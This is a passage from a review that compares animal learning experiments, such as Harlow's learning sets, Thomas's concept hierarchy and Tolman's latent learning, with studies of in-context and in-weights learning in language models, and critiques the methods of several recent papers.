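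The paper's finding that perseveration was higher on the random schedule than on the fixed one may also be partly an artefact. Wang and colleagues suggest that models commit more strongly when the schedule is unpredictable. But on the random schedule, E can be better, then neither option, then E again. Under the paper's definition, a player who correctly stays with E is then persevering. This happens in about a quarter of the stretches the paper measures on the random schedule, and never on the fixed one. If the perseveration count in those stretches averaged about 18 trials, they alone would explain Gemini-3-Flash's increase from 7.2 to 10.1. They would also help explain why regret fell on the random schedule even as perseveration rose.

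Some of the DeepSeek figures do not fit the published rules. A stretch should end after 16 trials, yet perseveration averaged 27, so either the count continued past later switches or some stretches were longer than described. The total of 84 wins is also unexpectedly low, because even a player who never changed planets should win about 100 times.

Wang and colleagues also fitted learning rates to the choices, and for Gemini-3-Flash the result depended on the formula. When the formula updated only the chosen planet's value after each outcome, the model's learning rates on the fixed schedule were nearly equal, at 0.25 for wins and 0.26 for losses. When the formula also moved the other planet's value in the opposite direction, the rates were 0.37 for wins and 0.14 for losses. DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly learned from losses under either formula, so its result is more trustworthy.

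The experiment is decent evidence that Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 can reverse a choice when the prompt warns them that reversals may occur. It does not address Bitterman's question, because the paper averages over all the switches in a run (at least 15, by the published rules), which hides whether a model got faster from the first switch to the last. Newer models than the three tested are now available.

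*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) shows that predicting reversals is easier than making them. It tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, on a single reversal between two slot machines. Even a simple rule that repeats earlier choices can predict a player's next choice fairly well in this task. But when Centaur had to play the game, it moved away from the old machine only weakly on average, and in some of the 32 runs it didn't move away at all.

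### Inferring that everything has changed

Relearning one choice after a reversal doesn't require understanding the task. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, therefore used a task in which the answers to four invented words reverse together. Suppose "left" is correct for "baf" and "zir", and "right" for "teq" and "dru". All four answers then swap without warning, and the player answers "left" to "baf" and finds that this is now wrong. If "teq" comes next, a player who learns each word separately will still answer "right", but one who infers from "baf" that everything has swapped will answer "left", even though "teq" has not appeared since the switch.

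Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions with each of 11 open base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each session had up to 320 trials and 10 to 16 stretches. They classed a session as showing inference if the model did significantly better than chance on words it had not yet seen since the switch. Only 16.2% of the base models' sessions passed, but the rate rose steeply with model size. People passed more often, though the researchers had excluded 17 of the 58 human sessions for accuracy below 80%, a stricter requirement than they applied to the models.

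The rate is low partly because the test is demanding. If a session has 12 switches and each provides one such answer, the model must get at least 10 right to pass. A model that was right 70% of the time would pass in only about a quarter of its sessions, so many failed sessions may have involved some inference.

The successes also have a simpler explanation than a general rule that everything reverses. The same two sets of answers alternate throughout a session, so from the second switch onwards, the prompt already contains a stretch with the answers that now apply. A model could find that stretch by matching the new answer to "baf", then copy the answer to "teq" from it. The model would still be usefully inferring which set of answers applies, but this is close to what induction heads do. Only the first switch rules out this strategy, and the published analysis pools all the switches.

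According to the paper's methods, the prompt recorded the correct answer and its reward after every trial, whatever the model had chosen. The models therefore learned from corrected examples instead of their own mistakes. This is easier, because they did not have to work out the right answer from a loss.

The study focuses on what happened inside the models. For each of the four words, such as "baf", imagine an arrow from the model's average activation under one set of answers to its average activation under the other. If all four arrows are parallel, the model represents the current set of answers separately from the words, and evidence from one word can update the rest. The average similarity of the arrows was 0.495 in sessions with inference and 0.407 in sessions without it (1 would mean exactly parallel). A classifier trained to tell the two sets of answers apart using one pair of words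 was right on another pair 85% of the time in sessions with inference and 75% of the time in the others. The words were equally easy to identify in both kinds of session, so the difference was specific to the set of answers.

Zeng and Wang then trained the models only to make such arrows more parallel, and the share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%. This training improved accuracy on the first inferred answer by 21 percentage points when applied only to late layers, and by 5 points, which was not statistically significant, when applied only to early layers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task brought the share of sessions with inference to 76.1%. It also made the arrows more parallel, although it was not designed to.

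These results support a causal role for the geometry. However, the training labels identified which set of answers applied on each trial, so the training gave the models information about the task as well as shaping their activations. It also changed their weights. The mechanism in the original models is therefore only partly known, and altering their activations directly would give better evidence of how they make the inference.

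In one of the paper's supplementary results, the geometry in the later layers became clearer from the early to the late part of a session, with the weights fixed. This result comes closest to Bitterman's sign. It would be easy to check in the same data whether the models also relearned faster as a session went on.

### Learning sets gained in training

Before large language models existed, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues reproduced Harlow's result in recurrent neural networks, which carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens (*Learning to reinforcement learn*, 2016). On each trial, a network turned its view towards one of two photographs and received a reward of 1 or −1. The same photograph earned the reward of 1 throughout an episode of up to ten trials, and the next episode used new photographs.

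After training, the researchers froze the weights and tested the networks on photographs they had never seen. The successful networks guessed on the first trial and chose correctly from the second trial on, whether or not the first guess was right. Only 43% of training runs with the better design, and 26% with a simpler one, reached this level after 100,000 episodes. Harlow's monkeys needed a few hundred problems, although, unlike the networks, they did not also have to learn to see.

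In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained networks on Harlow's six-trial format. The networks' accuracy at successive stages of training looked much like the monkeys', but the published curves average only the 14 of 50 networks that reached top performance.

These networks learn in two ways. During training, an algorithm changes the weights very slowly; afterward, the weights stay fixed and the running state changes after every outcome. In another of the 2018 experiments, the training algorithm had a learning rate of 0.00005, while the rate estimated from the frozen network's choices was thousands of times higher. This estimated rate also rose when the rewards became less stable, as it does in people. In a reversal task, a single unexpected outcome for one target immediately changed the value the network predicted for the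 other, much like the inference from "baf" to "teq".

The learning set is therefore a product of in-weights learning, and only its use on a new problem resembles in-context learning. Similarly, *MetaICL* (2021) tunes the weights of a pretrained language model on many tasks, each presented as a few examples, so that the model learns unfamiliar tasks better from examples alone. Not every system fits this division between the two kinds of learning. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks* (2022) describes a network that solves a simplified version of Harlow's task by changing its own connections as it acts.

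It is not clear whether Harlow's monkeys got better at learning through slow changes in the connections in their brains or through an accumulating running state. The 2018 paper proposes that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, which then learns quickly through its changing activity. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026) reports recordings from rats as they learned a new rule for how food ran out and was replenished. The activity patterns in their prefrontal cortex changed systematically as they learned, which fits the proposal, but an accumulating running state could also alter activity in this way.

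### Learning to learn within one prompt

A language model would gain a learning set in context if it read a series of problems and solved the later ones faster. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2023) tested for this in a version of GPT-3. One prompt described five machines, each of which used a different linear function to turn an input number into an output number. The model saw each machine's examples one at a time and predicted the next output. Its error fell as it saw more examples from each machine, and also from one machine to the next.

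GPT-3 improved from one machine to the next because it learned what kind of function to predict. All the machines' functions sloped downwards and most of their outputs were negative. GPT-3 initially predicted rising functions with positive values, but after two machines it predicted falling ones. A longer prompt alone would not shift the predictions in the right direction, so this is good evidence that the model learned something general from the earlier machines.

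The researchers also had GPT-3 play in five imaginary casinos, choosing between two slot machines ten times in each. It improved from casino to casino, but the fitted effect of an extra casino was about a seventh of the effect of an extra trial. Its average guess about the payout fell from 545 points before the first casino to 6.5 by the end, much closer to the true average of zero. GPT-3 also chose the machine with the higher estimated value more consistently, which Coda-Forno and colleagues interpret as a change of strategy. This could be a simple learning set, or a growing tendency to repeat earlier choices as the record gets longer. They did not test the second explanation with a control that used equally long but uninformative casinos.

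On 42 real-world datasets, most of the benefit of earlier tasks appeared before the model had seen any examples of the new task, because it had already learned the range of plausible answers. Such knowledge wouldn't help in Harlow's experiment, where nothing can improve the first choice and a learning set shows only from the second trial on. GPT-4 gave similar results on these datasets but was slightly less accurate. As evidence for a learning set in Harlow's sense, these results get the lowest grade, "resemblance only".

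Harlow's own procedure would be a better test, and it fits easily into a prompt. Each problem would use two new invented words for six trials. The experimenter would set the first choice in the log, making it win in half of the problems and lose in the other half, and record the model's second choice. Second choices after wins and after losses need to be scored separately, because a model that merely repeats the first choice will seem to have learned the "win-stay" half of "win-stay, lose-shift".

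A current model might well have learned that strategy in training and use it from the first problem, leaving no room for improvement. The experimenter could then alternate the winning word on every trial, so that the right strategy is to switch after a win and stay after a loss. If second choices improved over 50 such problems, but not after 50 problems with random outcomes, the model would have acquired the learning set from the prompt. The same prompt format could test for Bitterman's sign by comparing the number of errors after the first, fifth and twentieth reversals of a single pair.

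## Do language models learn concepts and rules from examples?

Language models can learn some concepts and rules from examples in a prompt. The best evidence is for sameness. A pretrained model can continue a pattern such as "the third word repeats the first" with arbitrary words, and researchers have traced much of the mechanism. The evidence for conditional and biconditional rules (Thomas's levels 7 and 8) is weaker, mainly because a model could pass the existing tests by remembering each item's label.

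### Many discriminations at once

At Thomas's level 5, an animal remembers many separate choices, as Rensch's horse did with twenty pairs. A researcher could test a language model for this by listing pairs of invented words in a prompt, marking one word in each pair as correct at random, and returning to the early pairs after many others. The test would measure how accuracy falls as the number of pairs grows. No known study has run it on a large pretrained model. The closest results come from Qiao's small transformers, which learned to recall lists of up to 16 cues and outcomes.

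With softmax attention, new pairs leave old ones intact but reduce the share of attention each old pair receives. Suppose the right entry scores 5 points higher than every other entry. By the softmax formula, it receives 89% of the attention in a list of 20 entries but only 13% in a list of 1,000. Training can widen this gap in scores, so these figures are an illustration, not a predicted limit.

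In-weights learning suffers from a more destructive kind of interference called catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the weights had stored. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, trained small transformers on all the examples of one category and then all the examples of another. Accuracy on the first category collapsed during the second stage, but it did not collapse when the two categories alternated at random.

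The same experiments suggest that the two kinds of learning trade off against each other. Russin and colleagues randomly cut off attention to some examples in the context, to imitate a heavier load on working memory. The networks then generalised worse from context and made more errors. The errors caused larger weight changes, so the networks later remembered the examples better without any prompt. People also retain more after learning under a heavier memory load.

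### Class concepts and new combinations

A clean test of whether a model can learn a class concept needs new items and a category the model does not already know. Russin and colleagues met both conditions with small transformers. Each of their 64 items combined two features, with eight possible values per feature. The network saw labels for 32 items and had to classify the rest. After practice on many similar tasks, it could do this from context alone when one feature decided the category, but it struggled when the category depended on both features together.

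Their main experiment tested whether learners can combine two things they have learned separately. Each of 25 coloured animals had a place on a five-by-five grid, with its colour determining one coordinate and the kind of animal determining the other. Learners studied nine of the 25 (every animal in one colour and one animal in every colour) and then had to place the other 16. A learner who knows where blue things go and where alligators go can place a blue alligator without having seen one.

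In blocked practice, all the examples with the shared colour came before those with the shared animal, or the other way round. In interleaved practice, the same nine examples came in random order. (Blocked practice is unrelated to Kamin blocking.)

| Learner | Performance on new combinations | Better order of practice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 47 of 58 generalised after blocked practice, 36 of 60 after interleaved | Blocked |
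| Small transformer, in-weights learning only | Poor in both orders | Interleaved, for the studied examples |
| Small transformer, in-context learning | Nearly perfect after blocked practice | Blocked |
| GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, in-context learning | Good | Blocked |

The small transformer did better with blocked practice because its earlier training had used blocked sequences, so it shows only that in-context learning can benefit from blocking. The results from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are more informative because nobody had trained these models for the task. Their success depended on a simple rule, however, and both did badly when Russin and colleagues rotated the grid so that any change of colour or animal changed both coordinates.

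The failure of in-weights learning is also a limited result, because it comes from networks that started with random weights and were trained only on this task. The two large models might have generalised better after fine-tuning, but Russin and colleagues did not test this.

### Sameness and oddity

Sameness, a relative class concept, also has to be tested with new items. *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022) does this with neural networks by training and testing them on different objects.

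Small networks can pass such tests after suitable training. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, proved that transformers trained on enough data learn a large family of abstract relations and extend them to symbols absent from the training. They also proved that classical fully connected networks, which lack attention, fail to do this. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) reports, however, that a network without attention extended sameness to new symbols when it first converted each symbol into a vector through a randomly initialised table. The network generalised better the more symbols it had trained on, much as pigeons matched new items after training with three stimuli but not with two. In all this work, the networks acquired the concept through in-weights learning.

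Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a pretrained model, Llama3-70B. The prompt gave two examples of a pattern and the start of a third:

*lom fep lom, tav rix tav, dax wug*

The right continuation is "dax". In other prompts, the third word repeated the second. The researchers drew the words at random from the model's vocabulary and never reused one within a prompt's examples, so familiar associations could not help. The model got 95% right. Yang and colleagues propose that it works in three steps:

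1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the last word of each complete example with the words before it. At the second "lom", they find that it matches the first word, and they copy that word's position in the example instead of the word itself. The result works like a variable that means "same as the first".
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" look back from the end of the prompt to the last word of each complete example. They retrieve the variable stored there and predict that it comes next.
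3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" turn the variable back into a word. They find the first word of the unfinished example, which is "dax".

To test this, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same word ended an example but played a different role. Moving the activations of the first two kinds of head from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer that the other pattern required. Disabling the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost every head was disabled. The scores that identify the heads in step 2 hardly correlated with the scores that identify ordinary induction heads (*r* = 0.13), so the heads in step 2 were mostly not ordinary induction heads.

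The variables were not perfectly abstract, since the activations carried some information about the particular words, and the tests of individual heads used only 20 prompts at a time. Still, the evidence that Llama3-70B uses sameness in these two patterns reaches the highest grade, "mechanism known".

Oddity would be a harder test of the same concept. If a model had to name the odd one out of three words, its tendency to copy repeated words would favour the wrong answer. No known study has given a language model a series of oddity problems with new words each time.

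### Matching one relation to another

In relational match-to-sample, the learner matches relations instead of objects. For example, a pair of identical cups goes with a pair of identical shoes, not with a cup and a shoe. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) gave a version of this task to models that take images as well as text. Two sample images shared a nonsense name, and each showed three objects in a pattern such as small, large, small. The model then chose which of two new images had the same name. One repeated the pattern with new objects, while the other reused objects from the samples but broke the pattern.

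When answering directly, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the pattern every time, while GPT-5.4-mini chose it 32% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 43%. These scores measure a preference, since neither choice is strictly wrong. The smaller models could evidently detect the pattern, because asking them to reason step by step raised their scores to 83% and 100%, respectively. Scores also rose with size among open models, from 26% for the smallest Gemma-4 model to 100% for the one with 31 billion parameters.

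However, the images had an unintended clue. All the objects in a sample had the same shape, as did those in the image that repeated the pattern, while the other image mixed shapes. A model could therefore get a perfect score by choosing the image with uniform shapes, without comparing the patterns of size and colour. This clue probably does not explain all of the results, because small random changes to the objects' colours and sizes made the models choose the pattern less often, even though the shapes stayed uniform.

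The models' early layers grouped the images by their objects, and later layers in the more successful models grouped them by pattern. When Minegishi and colleagues switched off the three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B that contributed most to choosing the pattern, its direct answers fell to chance. With the same heads off, the model scored 100% when it reasoned step by step, so written reasoning evidently reaches the answer through a different mechanism.

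Zentall and colleagues reviewed comparable research on animals in 2008. Pigeons can learn to tell a display of 16 identical icons from one of 16 different icons, and they respond correctly to icons they have never seen. They do much worse when the displays contain only a few icons. One explanation is that they respond to the amount of variety, which information theory measures as entropy. Entropy is 0 bits for identical icons and 4 bits for 16 different ones, but only 1 bit for two different ones. Baboons have matched displays by whether the icons within each were the same or different, and they also did better with many icons.

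More objects also helped the models. InternVL3-14B chose the pattern 10% of the time when each image had 2 objects and 83% of the time when each had 20. Variety may explain this result too, since the image with mixed shapes was usually the more varied one. A cleaner test would give both images the same number of shapes, colours and sizes and change only their arrangement.

### Conjunctions, conditionals and biconditionals

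The largest test of logical rules is *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025, *Journal of Memory and Language*), which gave ten language models a task that people had already done. The learner sees a group of one to five objects, such as a small blue rectangle, and decides which of them fit a hidden rule. The learner then sees the correct labels before moving on to the next group. The groups were arranged in lists of 25, or about 75 objects, and about 22 people had completed each list.

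Of the 112 rules, 34 needed only propositional logic, which joins features with "not", "and", "or" and "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both). The other 78 needed first-order logic, because they referred to other objects in the group, as in "the only blue object". The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the objects.

| Learner | Propositional rules | First-order rules |
|---|---|---|
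| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91.6% | 74.0% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |

Propositional rules were easier than first-order rules for people and for every model except the small GPT-2. The study does not compare difficulty rule by rule, so it does not show whether models and people find the same rules hard within each group. Its closest measure is how well a model predicts people's answers to each object. Gemma-7B predicted 84.8% of the variation in those answers on new lists, but only after Loo and colleagues had fine-tuned it on people's answers to the same rules. GPT-4 predicted about 48% without this fine-tuning.

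The high scores on propositional rules may reflect memory for labels rather than rule learning. Three sizes, three colours and three shapes make 27 kinds of object. If all kinds are equally common, about nine in ten objects in the last quarter have already appeared with their labels. A model that copied those labels and guessed the rest would score about 96%, as well as most of the best models did. Copying fails for first-order rules, where the right label depends on the other objects in the group. Reliance on copying could therefore explain why models did worse on those rules.

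Copying cannot fully explain the results. GPT-4 scored 90.8% on propositional rules over the entire list. (The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds* mistakenly gives this as the last-quarter score.) About a third of the objects in a list would be new, so GPT-4 must have labelled at least 73% of these correctly. That suggests some generalisation, although always answering "false" would do as well for a rule that few objects fit. Scoring only the new objects would settle whether GPT-4 generalised. Until then, the results are better evidence for level 5, remembering many separate answers, than for the levels above it.

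GPT-4's descriptions of the rules support the same conclusion. When Loo and colleagues asked it to state the rule before labelling, its final description was equivalent to the true rule for 15 of the 34 propositional rules and none of the first-order ones. A Bayesian model, which builds candidate rules from logical operators and weighs them against the evidence, found 28 of the 34 propositional rules. GPT-4 tended to combine features of earlier positive examples. Stating a rule also lowered its accuracy in the last quarter from 98.7% to 93.4%, as one would expect if it had been relying partly on memory.

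Three of the rules used "exclusive or", the negation of a biconditional. Two of them, "circle exclusive-or not blue" and "not (circle exclusive-or blue)", are equivalent to "circle if and only if blue", so they test Thomas's highest level. GPT-4's descriptions of these two fitted only 74% and 53% of the known labels. But when it did not have to describe the rules, it must have labelled at least about 85% of the late objects correctly under the three rules, because its average was 98.7%. Evidently it could give the right answers without being able to state the rule.

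The results for conditionals are also mixed. "Circle implies blue" and "not blue implies not circle" are logically the same rule, but GPT-4 described it correctly for only one of the two lists. The Bayesian model did the same, so the particular examples probably mattered more than the form of the rule.

**The order of difficulty.** A classic experiment from 1961 allows a closer comparison with people. Eight objects vary in shape, size and colour, and there are six ways of dividing them into two groups of four:

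- In Type I, one feature decides.
- Type II is an exclusive-or of two features.
- Types III to V mostly follow one feature but have exceptions.
- Type VI depends on all three features, so learners more or less have to memorise it.

People made fewer errors on Type II (3.2%) than on Types III to V (6.1% to 7.5%). *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2024) found that Claude 2 learned most types perfectly within three blocks of 16 trials but had more trouble with Type II than with Types III to V. A small transformer came closer to the human pattern after training on thousands of everyday sorting problems that Claude 2 had made up, such as telling healthy from unhealthy foods.

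Claude 2's order may have been like people's. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (2014) reports that people also find Type II harder than Types III to V in a wide range of circumstances. A learner that relies on similarity should find Type II harder, because its exclusive-or rule groups unlike objects together. The human order therefore depends on how people approach the task, so a single ranking of rules cannot serve as the standard for models.

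*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) reports that several models learned invented number concepts less well when the concepts' shortest logical descriptions were longer, which is also true of people. This fits the idea that complex rules are harder to learn, but it does not show that conditionals depend on class concepts, which Thomas's hierarchy requires.

The task in the Brown study is to judge whether an object fits a rule, whereas Burdyn and Thomas's monkeys had to use one thing to decide how to respond to another. A prompt could match the monkeys' task more closely by using "mip" to mean that the model should choose a pair of identical words, and "dax" a pair of different words. Every pair would be new, and the two cues would swap meanings in half of the prompts. To test the biconditional, the experimenter would then show a chosen pair and ask for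 the cue. Thomas worried that animals might learn this reverse direction as a separate rule, but a model could not do that if all its examples ran from cue to pair. No known study has run either test on a language model.

### Learning a rule or choosing a known one

The text used to train language models often contains words such as "same", "only" and "if". A model may therefore use the examples just to pick out a rule it already knows, which would be close to task recognition. Already having words for relations could help it considerably. In the research that Zentall and colleagues reviewed, chimpanzees matched pairs by relation after learning to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different".

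This objection matters less for which levels a model has reached, because Thomas's tests establish that an animal can use a concept, wherever it came from. Newly hatched ducklings pass one of these tests with almost no experience. The objection matters a great deal for the claim that a model learned the concept from the prompt. Loo and colleagues themselves conclude that their models test combinations of concepts they already had, and add that people must do the same.

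Choosing a combination is still more than recognising a familiar task. Rules about single objects can divide the 27 kinds in the Brown study in 2²⁷ (about 134 million) ways, and a model cannot have practised them all. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4 saw strings of zeros and ones, labelled either by the first digit or by the majority of three particular digits. GPT-4 used the first-digit rule, which is simpler, when both rules fitted the examples, and the majority rule when only that one fitted. "Majority" is a familiar idea, but English has no word for the majority of three arbitrary positions, so the model had to infer the positions from the examples.

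The Brown study also fine-tuned Gemma-7B on 92 of the 112 rules and tested it on the other 20, to see how it handled new rules. The model predicted people's answers about as well as a version tuned on all 112. However, at least one of the 20 rules was not new, because the test rule "circle exclusive-or not blue" is logically equivalent to the training rule "not (circle exclusive-or blue)".

Two rules were a better test because they depended on whether an object had the majority or minority colour in its group, an idea absent from all 112 training rules. Tuning on the 112 rules made almost no difference to the model's results on these two. When Loo and colleagues added the minority rule to the training, the share of variation in people's answers that the model could predict on the majority rule rose only from 0 to 22%. The model could recombine familiar ideas, but training helped little when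 a rule depended on an unfamiliar one.

Small transformers trained on algebra problems avoid the problem of earlier language training. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) found that these models did more than copy earlier answers. For instance, they could compare several facts in the prompt to work out which symbol leaves the others unchanged, as zero does in addition. But they were trained on problems of this kind, so they too applied a method they had already learned.

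An experimenter could test a large model on rules of similar complexity, some that English has a word for ("the largest object") and some that it doesn't ("the object with the colour of the one two places earlier"). If the model needed far more examples to learn the rules without a word, even after practice with the same format, it would mostly be choosing among concepts it had already learned from language.

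## Do language models learn without reward, or by watching others?

Language models don't need a reward to learn from a prompt, since most prompts contain none. Latent learning also requires the learner to be able to use what it learned later, for a new purpose. Models can usually do this with facts stated in the prompt, but often fail with facts from their training or with patterns they had to infer. They also copy one another readily, though few tests show whether they copy an action, a goal or a choice that worked.

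### Tolman and Honzik's rats

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze. *Tell me why* recounts that one group found food at the end from the first day and improved steadily, while another never found food and improved little. The third group found no food until the eleventh day. Its errors then dropped suddenly, and it caught up with and even overtook the group that had always found food.

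This was a problem for stimulus-response theories, which *Goals and Habits in the Brain* calls the bedrock of psychology in the first half of the twentieth century. In these theories, learning strengthens connections between what an animal senses and what it does. If only reward strengthens the connections, the third group should have improved from day 11 about as slowly as the first group did at the start. The rats had apparently learned the maze before they were given food, and the food gave them a reason to use what they knew.

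A defender of reinforcement could reply that getting out of the maze was a small reward, which might have strengthened the correct turns a little, and that the food then made the rats more eager. But this reply still depends on a distinction between what an animal has learned and what it does. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, describe another finding that is harder to explain this way. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but when they were hungry or thirsty later, they rushed to the right place. A single habit of turning left or right could not have led them to food when they were hungry and to water when they were thirsty.

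Tolman thought that rats form a "cognitive map", but latent learning doesn't prove that they do. He also relied on the 1946 sunburst maze, in which rats that had learned a roundabout route seemed to choose a direct one when the experimenters blocked the old path. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves report a meta-analysis that found poor replicability and little evidence that the rats took shortcuts.

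### Joining events that never occurred together

Two conditioning procedures test whether an animal can connect a cue with an outcome that never accompanied it:

- In sensory preconditioning, a light and a tone first occur together without any reward. The tone then comes before food. If the animal later responds to the light, it has joined the two links.
- In second-order conditioning, the tone comes before food first, and the light then accompanies the tone without food.

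Sensory preconditioning is a simple form of latent learning, because the link between light and tone has no use when the animal learns it. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce it, because there is no prediction error in the first phase and no light in the second. *Predictive representations* makes the same point about temporal-difference learning, a related rule that predicts reward over time. Sensory preconditioning does not require a large brain, since *Cognitive limits of larval Drosophila* cites evidence of it in adult flies and bees. Second-order conditioning is one of the five features of unlimited associative learning.

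*How common is a common error term* cites evidence for two explanations of sensory preconditioning. During the test, the light may remind the animal of the tone, which may then remind it of food. Or, when the tone is paired with food, the tone may remind the animal of the light, so that the light acquires its own link to food. Sensory preconditioning and second-order conditioning also differ in what the animal learns. In experiments reported in *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*, extinguishing the tone weakened the response to the light after sensory preconditioning but not after second-order conditioning.

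No known study has directly tested a language model for either effect. A prompt could show "wug" together with "mip", and "dax" together with "fep", while the panel is switched off. It would then show "mip" before "lomp" and "fep" before "tarv". A model that combines these pairs should predict "lomp" after "wug" and "tarv" after "dax". An induction head alone could not do this, since "lomp" never followed "wug". The experimenter could then swap the outcomes of "mip" and "fep". If the answers for "wug" and "dax" swapped too, the model would probably be working through the chain during the test.

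The closest evidence concerns in-weights learning. Lampinen and colleagues discuss a 2023 experiment in which separate training documents said that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. Models could then answer in German when asked to respond as Latent's AI. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that a chain of associations was enough to produce this result, and note that success rates in such experiments are usually low. Such a chain would be a poor example of reasoning, but it is one of the standard explanations of sensory preconditioning.

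### Latent learning from training

A language model trained on "X is Y's son" often fails to infer that "Y is X's parent", although it can do so if the first sentence is in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues argue that this weakness, called the reversal curse, is one case of a general failure of latent learning. They argue that in-weights learning stores information in a form that suits the training task, so the model cannot access it for a sufficiently different task.

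They tested this with small transformers trained from scratch. In the codebook benchmark, each of 4,096 codebooks paired 40 input symbols with output symbols. The models saw every codebook's definition and many messages encoded with it, but some pairs in certain codebooks appeared only in the definition. The models were then tested on encoding a message made up entirely of those pairs, without the definition in view.

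| Benchmark | What the model never practised | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | Encoding with pairs seen only in definitions | Near zero | Very good |
| Simple reversals | The reverse of 200 facts, after 19,800 other reversals | Near zero | Very good |
| Semantic structure | Reversals and other inferences about 1,100 entities | Fairly good with helpful associations, worse without them | Modest gain |
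| Mazes | Going to 5 of the 20 objects in each maze | Poor | Better, but far from perfect |

The codebook models could reproduce the definitions, and they could encode the unpractised symbols when the definition was in the prompt. But they could not combine these abilities to encode the symbols without the definition in the prompt. Ignoring the definitions does not explain this failure, because the models were also trained to predict them.

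The maze benchmark is closest to Tolman's experiments. An agent had often passed the five objects on its way to others but never had to go to them. Even its poor score somewhat overstates what it learned, since an agent can find some objects just by exploring.

To improve the results, Lampinen and colleagues gave the models an episodic memory, which stores particular past experiences. For each test, software put at least one relevant training document or episode into the context, usually with irrelevant ones. Neither irrelevant documents alone nor a much larger training batch helped. Retrieval also depended on practice at learning from context. When no training documents provided this practice, scores with retrieval were only about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks.

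Experiments on rats give the proposal some support. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for episodic memory, prevented latent learning in some experiments but not in others. However, Lampinen and colleagues used an "oracle" that always found a relevant experience. In one version of the maze task, the oracle also had to find an episode that started at or near the agent's current position. The results are good evidence that the right memory would help, but they don't show how a model would find it.

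### Maps built in context

Information in the prompt may be easier to use, but a model might first have to infer how that information is structured. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged ordinary words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid. Without showing the grid to the pretrained model Llama-3.1-8B, they gave it a list of words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. As the list grew, the model's internal representations of the words changed until a two-dimensional plot of them resembled the grid.

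The researchers measured this with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

*E* = Σᵢⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

Here *h*ᵢ is the average activation for word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar representations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a permitted next word.

The model retained its prior knowledge. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two strongest dimensions of its representations still showed the normal order of the week, and the new ring appeared in the next two. After enough examples, the model nevertheless followed the scrambled order well.

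Park and colleagues compared the model's accuracy with two simple copying rules, which assume that the model has learned a word's place after the word appears once or twice. Neither matched how accuracy rose, which excludes those two rules but not every form of copying. The map may also have a simple cause, because attention that blends each word with its recent neighbours would bring neighbours closer together.

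A map in Tolman's sense has to be useful for something new. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. After a similar walk, the models saw examples of a rule such as "answer with the word two squares down" and had to apply it to another word. This tests latent learning because nothing in the walk indicates that the rule will matter.

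The models did badly, even though their activations contained the map. Their best scores were about 40% on a four-by-four grid. For the one-step rule, this is hardly better than picking a random neighbour from the walk, which is right about a third of the time. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The map was also less distinct in the activations for the rule's examples than in those for the walk.

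GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing, did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When given the coordinates, the Gemini models were almost perfect. Newer models may do better, but these experiments are the best available test of latent learning within a prompt. They suggest that models use stated facts much more flexibly than patterns they have inferred.

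Training can produce maps that a model does use. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to choose the best move in many five-by-five grids, given a record of earlier exploration. In new grids, it usually did almost as well as possible after encountering the reward once. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the model took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves. The map formed about equally well when they removed the reward from the record, so the model did not need reward to build it.

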